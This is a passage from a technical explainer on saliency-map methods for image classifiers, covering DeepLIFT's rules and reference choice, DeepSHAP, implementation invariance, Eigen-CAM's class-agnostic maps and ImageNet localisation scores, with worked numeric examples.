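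| Network and input | Gradient | Gradient times input | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated unit at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ at 12 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| $\min(3, 2)$ | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

RevealCancel's averaging comes from Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint payoff among the players in a game. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the payoff when that player joins, taken over every possible order of joining. In a network, an input "joins" by switching from its reference value to its actual value. In the minimum example, whichever input switches second raises the output from 0 to 2, so each input has a Shapley value of 1, the same value RevealCancel gives.

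Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for photographs. Even if each pixel counts as a single input, the inputs of a 100 × 100 pixel image have 10,000! possible orders. At each unit, RevealCancel sorts the inputs into two groups, which have only two possible orders. This is a rough approximation, but it still needs only one backward pass.

I don't think the answer (0, 2) is simply a mistake, though. At (3, 2) the sail is the bottleneck, so a slightly stronger hull would change nothing. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, discuss a similar minimum and say that preferring either split is somewhat subjective.

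RevealCancel also has a weakness: it can give credit to inputs when the unit's output hasn't changed. Suppose the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ receives a positive change of 12 and a negative change of −5. The total is 7, so the output stays at 0 and Rescale gives both changes a score of 0. RevealCancel gives them +1 and −1, because the positive change would have activated the unit by itself. If weak inputs like these are noise, the map will be noisy too. For this reason, Shrikumar and colleagues preferred Rescale in the convolutional layers of their DNA network and RevealCancel in its fully connected layer, whereas on handwritten digits they used RevealCancel throughout.

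In practice, a map labelled "DeepLIFT" may well be a Rescale map. According to the original software's README, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *deeplift*, three popular alternatives (DeepSHAP, DeepExplain and Captum) lack RevealCancel. That warning is several years old, but *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) gives the Rescale rule's formulas for DeepLIFT. The package described in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) offers both rules and uses Rescale by default.

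### Max pooling

Neither rule handles max pooling, which has several inputs and isn't a weighted sum. This matters for VGG-16, which has five max-pooling layers. A simple approach is to use gradients, which pass everything to the cell with the largest value. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues listed how to go beyond this approach as an open question.

Suppose a max-pooling unit covers two cells, whose values are 3 and 6 on the reference and 3 and 1 on the photograph. The unit's output falls from 6 to 3. The largest cell on the photograph is the one that stayed at 3, so its difference-from-reference is zero, and its contribution is zero whatever multiplier it gets. The change of −3 is then missing from the map, which no longer adds up to the right total.

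According to the README on ecosyste.ms, DeepSHAP solves this by also considering the cell that was largest for the reference image. Here it would give the −3 to the cell that fell from 6 to 1. Koenen and Wright instead let users treat the layer as average pooling in the backward pass.

The problem doesn't arise with a reference of one flat colour, because all the cells in a pooling square have the same reference value, except perhaps near the image borders. It can arise when the reference is a blurred copy of the image or another photograph. The developers say it wasn't much of a problem for them in practice. Anyone can check for it by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the logit.

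### Why DeepLIFT explains logits

Shrikumar and colleagues apply DeepLIFT to the logit because probabilities can't rise above 1. Suppose a network adds two inputs to get a logit, then turns this into a probability with a sigmoid, the two-class version of softmax. With a reference of zeros, the probability starts at 0.5. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the probability rises to almost exactly 1, and the active input gets all of the 0.5 increase. If both inputs are 100, the probability is still about 1, so each gets 0.25. The first input's score has halved although its value is the same, while its contribution to the logit is 100 in both cases.

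Logits have a drawback of their own. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a patch of water that adds 3 to all 1,000 classes has no influence on the prediction. It still gets a score of 3 on the raw map for "boat". To correct for this, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting an input's average contribution across all $n$ classes:

$$\tilde{C}_k = C_k - \frac{C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n}{n}$$

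Here $C_k$ is the input's contribution to the logit of class $k$. The patch of water then gets a score of 0.

When Gupta and Arora made gradient-times-input maps for a picture of a handwritten 3, many pixels had positive scores on the maps for every digit they showed. A bright region on an uncorrected map may therefore have supported another class at least as strongly.

DeepLIFT can also compare two classes. If the water adds 3 to "boat" and 5 to "dock", subtracting the "dock" map from the "boat" map gives the water a score of −2. The resulting map answers "why 'boat' and not 'dock'?", which may be what the user wanted to know.

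### The reference decides what counts as evidence

A pixel's score is its multiplier times its difference from the reference. With a black reference, a black pixel has a difference of zero, so its score is zero even if the network relies on its darkness.

Suppose a network looks for a dark hull and a bright sail. It has one pixel for each, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and computes

$$S = 2(1 - x_{\text{hull}}) + x_{\text{sail}}$$

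The photograph has a black hull and a white sail, so $S = 3$. DeepLIFT gives these scores:

| Reference | Score of the reference | Hull | Sail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All white | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All mid-grey | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Every row uses the same network, photograph and arithmetic. DeepLIFT gives credit only to the sail when the reference is black and only to the hull when it is white. Each map correctly shares out the change in output from its own reference, but a viewer who doesn't know the reference can't tell which change it shows.

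*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the same effect on real photographs using integrated gradients, a related method that also multiplies by the difference from a reference. With a black reference, the map for a photograph of a killer whale didn't highlight the animal's black parts. Another example in the article is a hypothetical medical network whose reference is zero for every measurement. A patient with a blood sugar level of zero would get a score of zero for blood sugar, although that level would be fatal.

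There is a reasonable case for a black reference image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that has a score near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal, and a black image contains no objects. If black means "nothing here", black pixels ought to score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a near-zero score isn't enough by itself, because a tiny, carefully chosen change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its "elephant" score to zero, and the changed photograph would be a poor reference.

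But a network may not treat black as an absence of information. Klotz and colleagues covered part of a satellite image with a black rectangle, and the network's confidence that the image showed agricultural land rose from 0.90 to 0.99, even though the rectangle hid some of that land. They also point out that an all-zero baseline makes no physical sense in a thermal image, and that some near-infrared radiation is always present. Their warning is about methods that hide parts of an image, but a DeepLIFT reference also has to represent absence.

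Preprocessing can also make it hard to know which colour the reference is. Many networks take images from which the average colour of the training data has been subtracted. An input of zeros then represents a flat image of that average colour, so the map gives no score to average-coloured pixels, instead of giving none to black ones. Shrikumar and colleagues used an input of zeros after preprocessing as the reference for photographs in their 2016 work.

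Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the reference avoids having to choose a colour. Blurring keeps the rough layout and removes fine detail, so the scores show which details mattered. In an example in the README, a blurred reference made the outlines of objects stand out in small colour photographs. A black reference gave more confusing maps, perhaps because the network was also responding to colour. However, blurring hardly changes a pixel inside a large, smooth area, so that pixel gets a low score, and a plain dark hull might appear on the map as just an outline.

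*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* considers other reference images, each with a drawback, and doesn't recommend one over the rest. Random noise doesn't favour any colour, but some pixels in the photograph will happen to match it and get scores near zero. Giving every pixel the value farthest from its own avoids such matches, but the resulting image still contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it hardly represents absence.

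The README's rule of thumb is that a reference should keep the properties the user doesn't care about and scramble the ones they do. For DNA, the developers shuffle the sequence's letters, which destroys its patterns but keeps its composition. Photographs have no equally obvious reference. To find out whether a classifier uses the water or the boat, the best reference might be the same scene without the boat, if such a picture exists. The README calls the choice of reference an open problem.

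### Many references and DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT against a set of reference images, usually drawn from the training data, and averages the scores. Koenen and Wright explain that the averaged scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its average output for the references. Their software uses at most 100 references by default.

One example is a network that predicts bicycle rentals from the weather and the calendar. It predicted 2,994 rentals for one day, and the DeepSHAP scores added up to −1,416. These scores divide up the shortfall from the average prediction for the reference days, with cold weather as one of the causes. For a photograph, the corresponding question is why its "boat" score differs from that of a typical training image.

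Averaging the scores from several references can give a different result from using the average of those references. Take the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ at $x = 12$ again, with references of 0 and 24. Against 0, the output rises from 0 to 2, so the score is 2. Against 24, the output falls from 14 to 2, so the score is −12. The average score is −5. The mean of the two references is 12, the same as $x$, so the score against it is 0. In the same way, a mean image gives a score of 0 to any pixel that matches it, and it may not look like any image the network was trained on.

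Using many references reduces the chance that a pixel scores zero just because it matches one of them, but the calculation takes longer and the result depends on which images are in the set. If nearly all the references show open water, water will get little credit for a "boat" prediction, because the average reference score already includes its effect. Koenen and Wright say that DeepSHAP gives approximate Shapley values. The references still have to be chosen, since Shapley values also need a definition of an absent input.

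Choosing references at random can also create differences between maps that have nothing to do with the network. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*, written for DNA models, warns that comparisons between prediction tasks must use exactly the same reference sequences, because even two runs on the same task will differ slightly if their references differ. Comparing a "boat" map with a "gull" map likewise requires using the same reference images for both.

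Anyone who publishes a DeepLIFT map should therefore state which reference they used. Trying several references shows how much the map depends on that choice. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) count DeepLIFT among a family of methods whose signal is sensitive to differences between scanners, stains and institutions, so a reference that suits one hospital's slides may be a poor choice for another's. The summation-to-delta check can reveal a faulty calculation but not a poor reference, since all three rows of the hull-and-sail table pass it.

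### Two wirings of the same function

DeepLIFT can also give different scores for two networks that always produce the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every possible input. They argue that an attribution method should then give both the same scores, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Their counterexample uses these two networks:

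$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ when $x_1$ is at least 1 and output 0 when $x_1$ is below 1, so they are the same function.

At the input (3, 1), both output 1. With a reference of zeros, the sum inside the outer ReLU of $f$ rises by 2, from −1 to 1, with $x_1$ contributing 3 and $x_2$ contributing −1. The output rises by only 1, so Rescale uses a multiplier of 0.5 and gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5 and $x_2$ a score of −0.5.

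In $g$, the inner unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ rises from 0 to 2, so $x_1$ contributes 2, and $x_2$ contributes −1 as before. The outer ReLU receives 1 and outputs 1, so its multiplier is 1 and the scores are 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$.

The contributions differ because the two networks subtract the threshold at different points. $g$ subtracts 1 from $x_1$ before $x_2$ comes in, so only $x_1$'s contribution is reduced. $f$ subtracts 1 from the combined signal, so Rescale halves both contributions.

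Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the chain rule, which they say doesn't hold for finite differences in general. But the formula they use to show this has a single intermediate quantity, and in that case the rule does hold, because the intermediate difference cancels out. The problem arises when a unit combines several inputs. Rescale then has to divide the effect of a threshold among them, and the division depends on where in the network the threshold sits. Merging two successive linear layers, which moves no threshold, doesn't change Rescale's scores.

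Their own method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the reference $x^0$ to the image $x$ and accumulates the gradients of the output $F$ along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Gradients depend only on the function, so integrated gradients gives both $f$ and $g$ the scores (1.5, −0.5). It needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per image. It gives the same scores as Rescale on the earlier examples of the saturated unit, the threshold and the minimum. The README quotes independent researchers who found a very high correlation between the two methods and concluded that DeepLIFT was a good, faster approximation.

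RevealCancel happens to give (1.5, −0.5) for both $f$ and $g$ as well, but it isn't invariant in general. For example, suppose a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u + a - b)$, where the separate units $a$ and $b$ both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Since $a$ and $b$ always cancel, the network is equivalent to $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$. With $u = z = 1$ and a reference of zeros, the positive change is 2 and the negative change is −1. RevealCancel gives $u$ a score of 0.75 and $z$ a score of 0.25, even though $z$ has no effect on the output. Rescale gives them 1 and 0.

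The case for invariance is that people read these scores as showing what the output depends on. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that scores without invariance may carry information about the architecture. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) raises a similar concern, that the scores may reflect unimportant aspects of a model's structure instead of its decision surface. Sundararajan and colleagues add that training could arrive at either of two equivalent sets of weights by chance, and that the explanation shouldn't depend on which one it reached.

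Still, an explanation of a particular network may legitimately depend on its wiring. In $g$, the threshold applies to $x_1$ alone, and someone trying to repair or simplify that network would want to know this. Functional equivalence is also a strict condition, since two networks that agree on every test photograph can still differ on other inputs.

This reply works if the question is how the network computed its answer, but not if it is which pixels the answer depends on, because $f$ and $g$ depend on their inputs in exactly the same way. A DeepLIFT map mixes the answers to both questions, and a reader can't separate them by looking at the map. It's therefore risky to compare DeepLIFT maps from a VGG-16 and a ResNet and conclude that one relies more on the water, since some of the difference may come from how each network arranges its thresholds. Comparing two images, or two classes, within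 one network avoids this problem as long as the reference stays the same.

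## Eigen-CAM: the main pattern in the last convolutional layer

Eigen-CAM plots only the main pattern in the last convolutional layer. It doesn't use a class score, unlike CNN fixations and DeepLIFT, which both start from one and work back to the pixels.

### The calculation

For VGG-16, Eigen-CAM rearranges the last layer's activations into a matrix $A$ with one row for each of the 196 positions in the 14 × 14 grid and one column for each of the 512 channels. It then takes the singular value decomposition, or SVD:

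$$A = U\Sigma V^T = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

This writes $A$ as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern combines a picture $u_i$ over the positions with a list $v_i$ of channel weights, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. The patterns run from strongest to weakest, and Eigen-CAM plots the first:

$$L = A v_1 = \sigma_1 u_1$$

*CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) describes every CAM method as a weighted sum of feature maps. Eigen-CAM uses $v_1$ as the weights, which comes from the activations rather than from head weights or gradients.

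Muhammad and Yeasin write the activations as $O = W^T I$, where $I$ is the image and $W$ combines the weights of all the layers. No single matrix can give a CNN's activations for every image, because ReLUs and max pooling come between the convolutions. A matrix could reproduce the activations for any one photograph, but another photograph would need a different matrix.

This doesn't affect the software, which uses the real activations, but it weakens the paper's argument for the method. That argument depends on which features pass through all the linear transformations and stay in the direction of greatest variation. It also assumes that training preserves relevant features and smooths out the others. Even if that is true, a feature can be relevant to some of the 1,000 classes but not to the one the network chose.

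### Why the map cannot depend on the class

Let $g$ be the convolutional layers and $h_c$ the part of the head that computes the score for class $c$, so that $A = g(x)$ and $S_c = h_c(A)$ for an image $x$. The map is

$$L(x) = A\,v_1(A), \qquad A = g(x)$$

Neither $c$ nor $h_c$ appears in this formula, so changing the class or replacing the whole head leaves the map exactly as it was.

Users can easily miss this because the common software accepts a target class for every method. In Hugging Face's *AURA_CXR / pytorch_grad_cam /eigen_cam.py*, a copy of the library code, the Eigen-CAM function accepts a target category but never uses it. Someone who asks for "boat" and then for "gull" gets the same saliency map twice, without a warning.

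The proof concerns a trained network. The class labels shaped its convolutional filters during training, so its features do reflect the set of classes in a general way.

A small example shows how much the map can differ from the evidence for a class. Suppose the last layer has four positions and two channels, one that responds to gulls and one to sails. To score "boat", the head sums each channel over the positions, then multiplies the gull total by 0 and the sail total by 1.

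| Position | Gull channel | Sail channel | Contribution to "boat" | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here $A^TA$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 200 and 9, so $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and the map is (10, 10, 0, 0). Eigen-CAM highlights positions 1 and 2, although the whole "boat" score of 3 comes from position 3. If the only other class is "dock", with weights of (0, 0.5), the network predicts "boat" and the gulls have no influence on the decision.

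A trained network would probably make some use of its strongest channel, but Eigen-CAM's map can still go wrong because the size of an activation is partly arbitrary. If we multiply the sail filter's weights and bias by 10 and divide the head's weights on that channel by 10, every class score stays the same for every image. But the sail channel's activation at position 3 is now 30, its singular value of 30 exceeds the gull channel's 14.1, and Eigen-CAM's map switches to the sail. CAM's map for "boat" doesn't change, because the smaller head weight cancels the larger activation.

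Eigen-CAM therefore fails the requirement of implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues criticized DeepLIFT for failing. Its failure is more severe than DeepLIFT's in this example, because the two maps share no highlighted positions.

### Sign and centring

The SVD doesn't determine the sign of a pattern. Reversing both $u_1$ and $v_1$ leaves their product unchanged, so software may return either version.

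After a ReLU, no entry of $A$ is negative, so the nonzero entries of $A v_1$ all have the same sign. The example gives either (10, 10, 0, 0) or (−10, −10, 0, 0), and the positive one is clearly the one to plot.

Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting each column's mean, a step called centring. Muhammad and Yeasin's equations leave it out, but common software includes it. For example, AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images whose code is based on the popular pytorch-grad-cam library, subtracts each channel's mean because, according to a comment in the code, the image otherwise comes out negative. The code then sets negative values to zero, so an all-negative map would be blank.

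Centring prevents the blank map but makes the sign matter much more. The values of a centred map add up to zero, so one part of the image is positive and another negative, and clipping removes the negative part. For the four positions above, the centred map is about (5.1, 5.1, −5.3, −4.8), and clipping leaves positions 1 and 2. If the sign is flipped, clipping leaves positions 3 and 4, even though position 4 contains no activity. The AiTLAS code has no step for choosing the sign.

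This problem appears to be common in a related method. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) tested a map whose channel weights come from an SVD of the gradients. The sign was opposite to the average gradient on all 859 brain scans and on 90.7% of 1,401 photographs, so clipping kept the wrong part of the image. They attribute the opposite sign to the decomposition routine's sign convention. These figures don't apply directly to Eigen-CAM, but its software relies on the same kind of convention.

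Chung and Ying (2025), in *Seg-Eigen-CAM*, propose flipping the map's sign if its most negative value is larger in magnitude than its most positive one. This works on the uncentred example, but on the centred one it would select positions 3 and 4, because 5.3 is larger than 5.1. They designed the rule for a different matrix, of gradient-weighted activations, so it isn't a general fix for Eigen-CAM.

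Readers can't always tell from a published description which version produced a map. Arrighi and colleagues, for instance, give the formula without centring, but they generated their maps with pytorch-grad-cam, which centres the activations.

### Which layer to plot

The formula works for any convolutional layer, but most users choose the last one. Early layers detect edges and corners, so their main pattern is unlikely to pick out whole objects. The library's PyPI page, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, recommends the last entry of VGG's feature extractor. In PyTorch's standard VGG-16, this is the final pooling layer, so the map has 7 × 7 cells instead of 14 × 14. If users pass several layers, the library averages their maps.

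Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that a map has one value per cell, so it can't show where something lies within a cell. In their scans, pituitary tumours covered 1.41% of the image on average, or 0.9 of a cell on an 8 × 8 grid. They estimate that a target needs to cover about four cells for a map's peak to locate it reliably. Four cells are about 2% of the image on a 14 × 14 grid and 8% on a 7 × 7 grid.

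### The case for leaving out the class score

Muhammad and Yeasin think the main advantage of Eigen-CAM is that it doesn't use a class score. They argue that the features may be correct even when the label is wrong, because the fully connected layers have learned the boundaries between classes imperfectly. Eigen-CAM uses only the features, so the classifier's mistake doesn't affect its map.

The Eigen-CAM paper also criticizes gradients as noisy by nature. It argues that Grad-CAM and its successor Grad-CAM++ use only positive gradients and give more weight to larger ones, even if many channels carry the same information. Eigen-CAM needs no gradients, retraining or changes to the network.

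The distinction between features and classifier is useful because someone may want to know whether a network detected the dog in a photograph, regardless of how it labelled the dog.

The complaint about positive gradients doesn't fit Grad-CAM. Its formula averages all the gradients, positive and negative, and applies the ReLU only to the final sum. Gradients can be noisy, but they are Grad-CAM's only connection to the class score, so removing them removes that connection along with the noise.

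The redundancy argument counts against Eigen-CAM. Suppose the small network had 23 identical sail channels, each with 1/23 of the original head weight. The "boat" score would still be 3 and CAM's map would be the same. But the copies would have a combined singular value of $3\sqrt{23} \approx 14.4$, just above the gull channel's 14.1, so Eigen-CAM's map would highlight the sail instead of the gulls. The SVD gives more weight to a pattern that many channels repeat, whether or not the head needs the repetition.

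Skipping the backward pass should also save time, though this depends on the code. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' implementation, Eigen-CAM took 4,025 milliseconds per image and Grad-CAM took 916. They note that they could have used a form of the SVD that takes less computation.

### The collie and the dogsled

Muhammad and Yeasin illustrate their argument with two photographs that VGG-16 misclassified. The first is the "dogsled" photograph from their criticism of CNN fixations. VGG-16 ranked "collie" second for this photograph, at 0.133, and "Groenendael", a black Belgian sheepdog, third, at 0.088. Eigen-CAM highlighted the collie, which Muhammad and Yeasin counted as a success.

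It's hard to see what this map explains. It can't explain why the network chose "dogsled", because the calculation didn't use the "dogsled" score. It doesn't explain the collie's score of 0.133 either, since a different head could have raised that score to 0.9 or lowered it to zero without changing the map. The map only marks a region, which the people looking at it labelled "collie".

For the second photograph, the network's first choice was "stole" at 0.153, followed by "kimono" at 0.063 and "Windsor tie" at 0.055. Muhammad and Yeasin say that Eigen-CAM found the features for the Windsor tie, so this time they matched the map to the network's third choice. A map without a label is more likely to be judged correct if it can match any of the top few classes.

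The collie map does support a narrower claim, that the last convolutional layer responded strongly to the dog. This fits their suggestion that the features were right and the classifier wrong. It fits equally well with the possibility that the dog led the network to answer "dogsled". Photographs of dogsleds usually contain dogs, so features that respond to dogs may be good evidence for that label.

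Muhammad and Yeasin don't report either of two simple tests that could in principle separate these possibilities. One is to cover the dog and see whether the "dogsled" probability falls. The other is to train a new classifier on the same frozen features and see whether it can recognise the collie.

### When the map is still informative

In a network whose head is global average pooling and one linear layer, the CAM map for class $c$ is $A w_c$, where $w_c$ holds the head's weights for that class. Substituting the SVD gives

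$$A w_c = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot w_c)\, u_i$$

Each class's map is a mix of the same pictures $u_i$ in different proportions, and Eigen-CAM shows only $u_1$. If the first pattern accounts for nearly all the activity, the map for every class looks like $u_1$, unless $v_1 \cdot w_c$ is close to zero. This may happen with one large object on a plain background, where the active channels all respond to the same area. Eigen-CAM then shows roughly the right region, but not whether that region counted for the class or, when $v_1 \cdot w_c$ is negative, against it.

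Bouayed and colleagues measured how dominant the first pattern is by dividing the first singular value by the sum of all the singular values. In a ConvNeXt trained without labels, the share was around 30% to 40%. This measure understates the first pattern's share of the variance, which depends on squared singular values. In the gull-and-sail example, the first pattern's share is 82% by their measure, but it accounts for 96% of the variance. Even so, the entire "boat" score came from the remaining 4%, so a high share doesn't guarantee that the first pattern reflects the class score.

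Eigen-CAM can also help someone inspect a network's features. If the map highlights a watermark, the network represents the watermark strongly, which is a good reason to remove it and see whether the prediction changes. If the watermark is dark on the map, the result is much less informative, because the sail was also dark even though it determined the network's answer.

Eigen-CAM is most clearly useful for networks that produce no class score. In contrastive learning, for example, a network learns to give similar images similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. Arrighi and colleagues had to train an extra classifier to apply Grad-CAM to such networks, but could use Eigen-CAM directly. The map still doesn't show which regions determine the embedding, because it is computed without using any layers after the feature maps.

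Maps of this kind can depend on what the network learned to do. Bouayed and colleagues report that, for a photograph of a gymnast, maps from classifiers highlighted the gymnast and the balance beam, while maps from networks trained without labels also highlighted the crowd. They suggest that the background helps these networks tell images apart. But elsewhere in the paper they say that two of their own methods highlighted the crowd when applied to a classifier, which makes the contrast less clear.

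### More components, gradients and kernels

Muhammad and Yeasin also show maps of the second principal component and describe the two components as support for different categories. In the gull-and-sail example, the second component is (0, 0, 3, 0). This exactly matches the evidence for "boat", but only by coincidence, because components follow the strength of activity and have no fixed relation to classes. A 7 × 7 grid has at most 49 components, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Working out which component matters for "boat" requires the head's weights, which could be used to make a CAM map instead.

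Multivec-EigenCAM, from Bouayed and colleagues, combines all the components and gives weaker ones less weight:

$$\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\,\lvert A v_i \rvert$$

For the four positions, this gives about (10, 10, 0.6, 0). The sail now appears, but very faintly, and the map is still the same for every class.

They also propose replacing the SVD with a Tucker decomposition, which treats height, width and channels as separate dimensions instead of flattening the grid. They argue that flattening disrupts spatial relationships and makes the channel weights less accurate. But with the full-size matrices they specify, both decompositions give the same leading channel weights, because rotating the height and width axes doesn't change how the channels vary together. The improvements they report probably have another cause, such as taking absolute values or some detail of the code.

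Karmani, Sivakaran and colleagues (2024), in *KPCA-CAM*, object that Eigen-CAM uses only linear combinations of channels, although CNNs are non-linear. Their method compares the activations $x_i$ and $x_j$ at every pair of positions using a kernel, a function that measures similarity. One of their kernels is

$$K_{ij} = \tanh(\gamma\, x_i \cdot x_j + r)$$

with $\gamma = 0.1$. The map is $K$ times its own first eigenvector. In the four-position example, with $r = 0$, it again highlights positions 1 and 2. A kernel may describe the activations better, but the head's weights are still missing from the calculation.

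EigenGradCAM, another method in the library, makes the map depend on the class. It multiplies each activation by the gradient of the class score and then takes the first principal component. For "boat", this removes the gulls and leaves (0, 0, 3, 0).

The result is class-specific but can still mislead. If the head's weights for "boat" were (−1, 1), gulls would count against "boat", and the products would be −10 for each gull and 3 for the sail. The gulls would form the strongest pattern, and if the projection had the wrong sign, they would appear as bright evidence for "boat". The library's `eigen_smooth` option carries the same risk because it applies this projection to the weighted feature maps of Grad-CAM and other methods, so a picture labelled "Grad-CAM" may be a principal component.

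Chung and Ying developed Seg-Eigen-CAM for segmentation networks, which deal with several classes at once. They say that Eigen-CAM's independence from class scores is an advantage in image classification but a limitation in segmentation. Their method multiplies the activations by the absolute values of the gradients before the SVD. This makes the map depend on the chosen class, but it also gives equal weight to evidence for and against that class.

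Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues apply the SVD to the matrix of gradients instead of the activations. They use the reconstructed gradients as weights, one for each position and channel, so reversing the signs of both $u_1$ and $v_1$ has no effect. But if the layer feeds directly into global average pooling, each channel's gradient is the same at every position, and the method gives the same map as Grad-CAM.

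### Who says that the map is not class-specific

*Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* reports that Eigen-CAM had 545 citations in July 2025, compared with 31,032 for Grad-CAM. The applications it lists include analyzing medical images, assessing the severity of bone loss and locating faults in power grids.

Eigen-CAM is convenient for object detectors, which may return dozens of boxes for one image. Grad-CAM requires the user to choose one number from this output to explain, while Eigen-CAM needs only the feature maps. Because Eigen-CAM doesn't use the detector's output, it can't show why the detector drew a particular box or gave it a particular label.

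Users don't always know that Eigen-CAM's maps aren't specific to a class. Datature's *Understanding Your YOLOv8 Model with Eigen-CAM*, a guide from a software company, applies the method to a detector of red blood cells. It states that Eigen-CAM can construct heatmaps for all of the model's classes, and a comment in its code says readers can change the component number to see other maps. Those maps show other components of the activations, not other classes. PyPI's page more accurately describes Eigen-CAM as having "no class discrimination, but seems to give great results".

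Medical and biological papers vary in the same way. *Benchmarking Class Activation Map Methods for Explainable Brain Hemorrhage Classification* (2025) correctly describes Eigen-CAM's maps as class-agnostic. But its introduction to CAM methods in general describes them as highlighting the regions that contribute most to a model's decision, which is not true of Eigen-CAM.

*Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) judged by eye that Eigen-CAM located a bacterial colony more accurately than the other methods compared. According to the caption, the highlighted areas contribute most strongly to the model's predictions, but the text qualifies this by stating that none of the methods clearly reveals a direct causal link between the colony and its assigned class.

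## What scores for locating objects show

It's hard to judge by eye which map locates an object best, so most papers compare their maps with boxes or outlines that people drew around the objects. The main numerical claims for CNN fixations and Eigen-CAM come from these comparisons. Both papers used the same ImageNet photographs but counted successes differently. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues later got much weaker results for Eigen-CAM on other images. None of these comparisons included DeepLIFT.

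### Overlap, peak and concentration

Intersection over union, or IoU, measures how well two regions match. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A box that matches the object's true box exactly scores 1. A box of the right size but shifted sideways by a third of its width scores 0.5, the usual pass mark. A saliency map has no edges, so researchers choose a threshold and keep only the pixels above it. Many then draw a box around those pixels.

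The pointing game needs no threshold. It counts a hit if the brightest pixel of the map lies on the object. A randomly chosen pixel has a chance of a hit about equal to the object's share of the image, so large objects are easy to hit.

Lift, which is calculated from the whole map, is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the object, divided by the object's share of the image. If a boat covers 20% of a photograph and half of the map's brightness falls on it, the lift is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. An even grey map has a lift of 1, which is chance level. The highest possible lift for this boat is 1 / 0.2 = 5.

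These scores can rank the same maps differently. Suppose one map highlights only the sail, which makes up a quarter of the boat, and another highlights the whole boat and an equal area of water. The sail map has an IoU of 0.25 and a lift of 5, while the broader map has an IoU of 0.5 and a lift of 2.5. The broader map scores higher on IoU even if the classifier uses only the sail.

### The ImageNet error rates

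Mopuri and colleagues tested CNN fixations on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They drew one box per image and required an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated box. Muhammad and Yeasin later added a row for Eigen-CAM to the same table. The numbers are error rates in per cent, so lower is better:

| Method | VGG-16 | AlexNet | ResNet-101 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
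| Pixel gradients | 61.12 | 65.17 | 57.97 | 61.31 | 67.49 |
| CAM | 57.20 | 67.19 | 48.34 | 60.09 | 55.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51 | 71.16 | 64.84 | 74.26 | 75.29 |
| CNN fixations | 55.22 | 65.70 | 54.31 | 57.53 | 56.72 |
| Eigen-CAM | 47.67 | 53.02 | 55.26 | 46.28 | 55.07 |

These figures are now mostly of historical interest, but they are each paper's main evidence for its method. Of the first four methods, CNN fixations had the lowest error on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet and the second lowest on the other three networks. Eigen-CAM appears to beat every other method on every network except ResNet-101.

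Muhammad and Yeasin report that Eigen-CAM improves results by 12, 7.5, 11 and 2.7 percentage points on AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and DenseNet-121. The first three figures match Eigen-CAM's lead over the next best method in their table, but its lead on DenseNet-121 is only 0.3 points. They write that they took the figures for every earlier method except Grad-CAM from the CNN fixations paper. Their Grad-CAM figures are also identical to that paper's, so they probably measured only Eigen-CAM's figures themselves.

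### A hit with the wrong label

The Eigen-CAM row doesn't belong in the same table as the others. Mopuri and colleagues count a hit only if the network manages "to get the prediction correct and obtain a minimum of 0.5" IoU, so a photograph the network mislabels counts as an error however good the box is.

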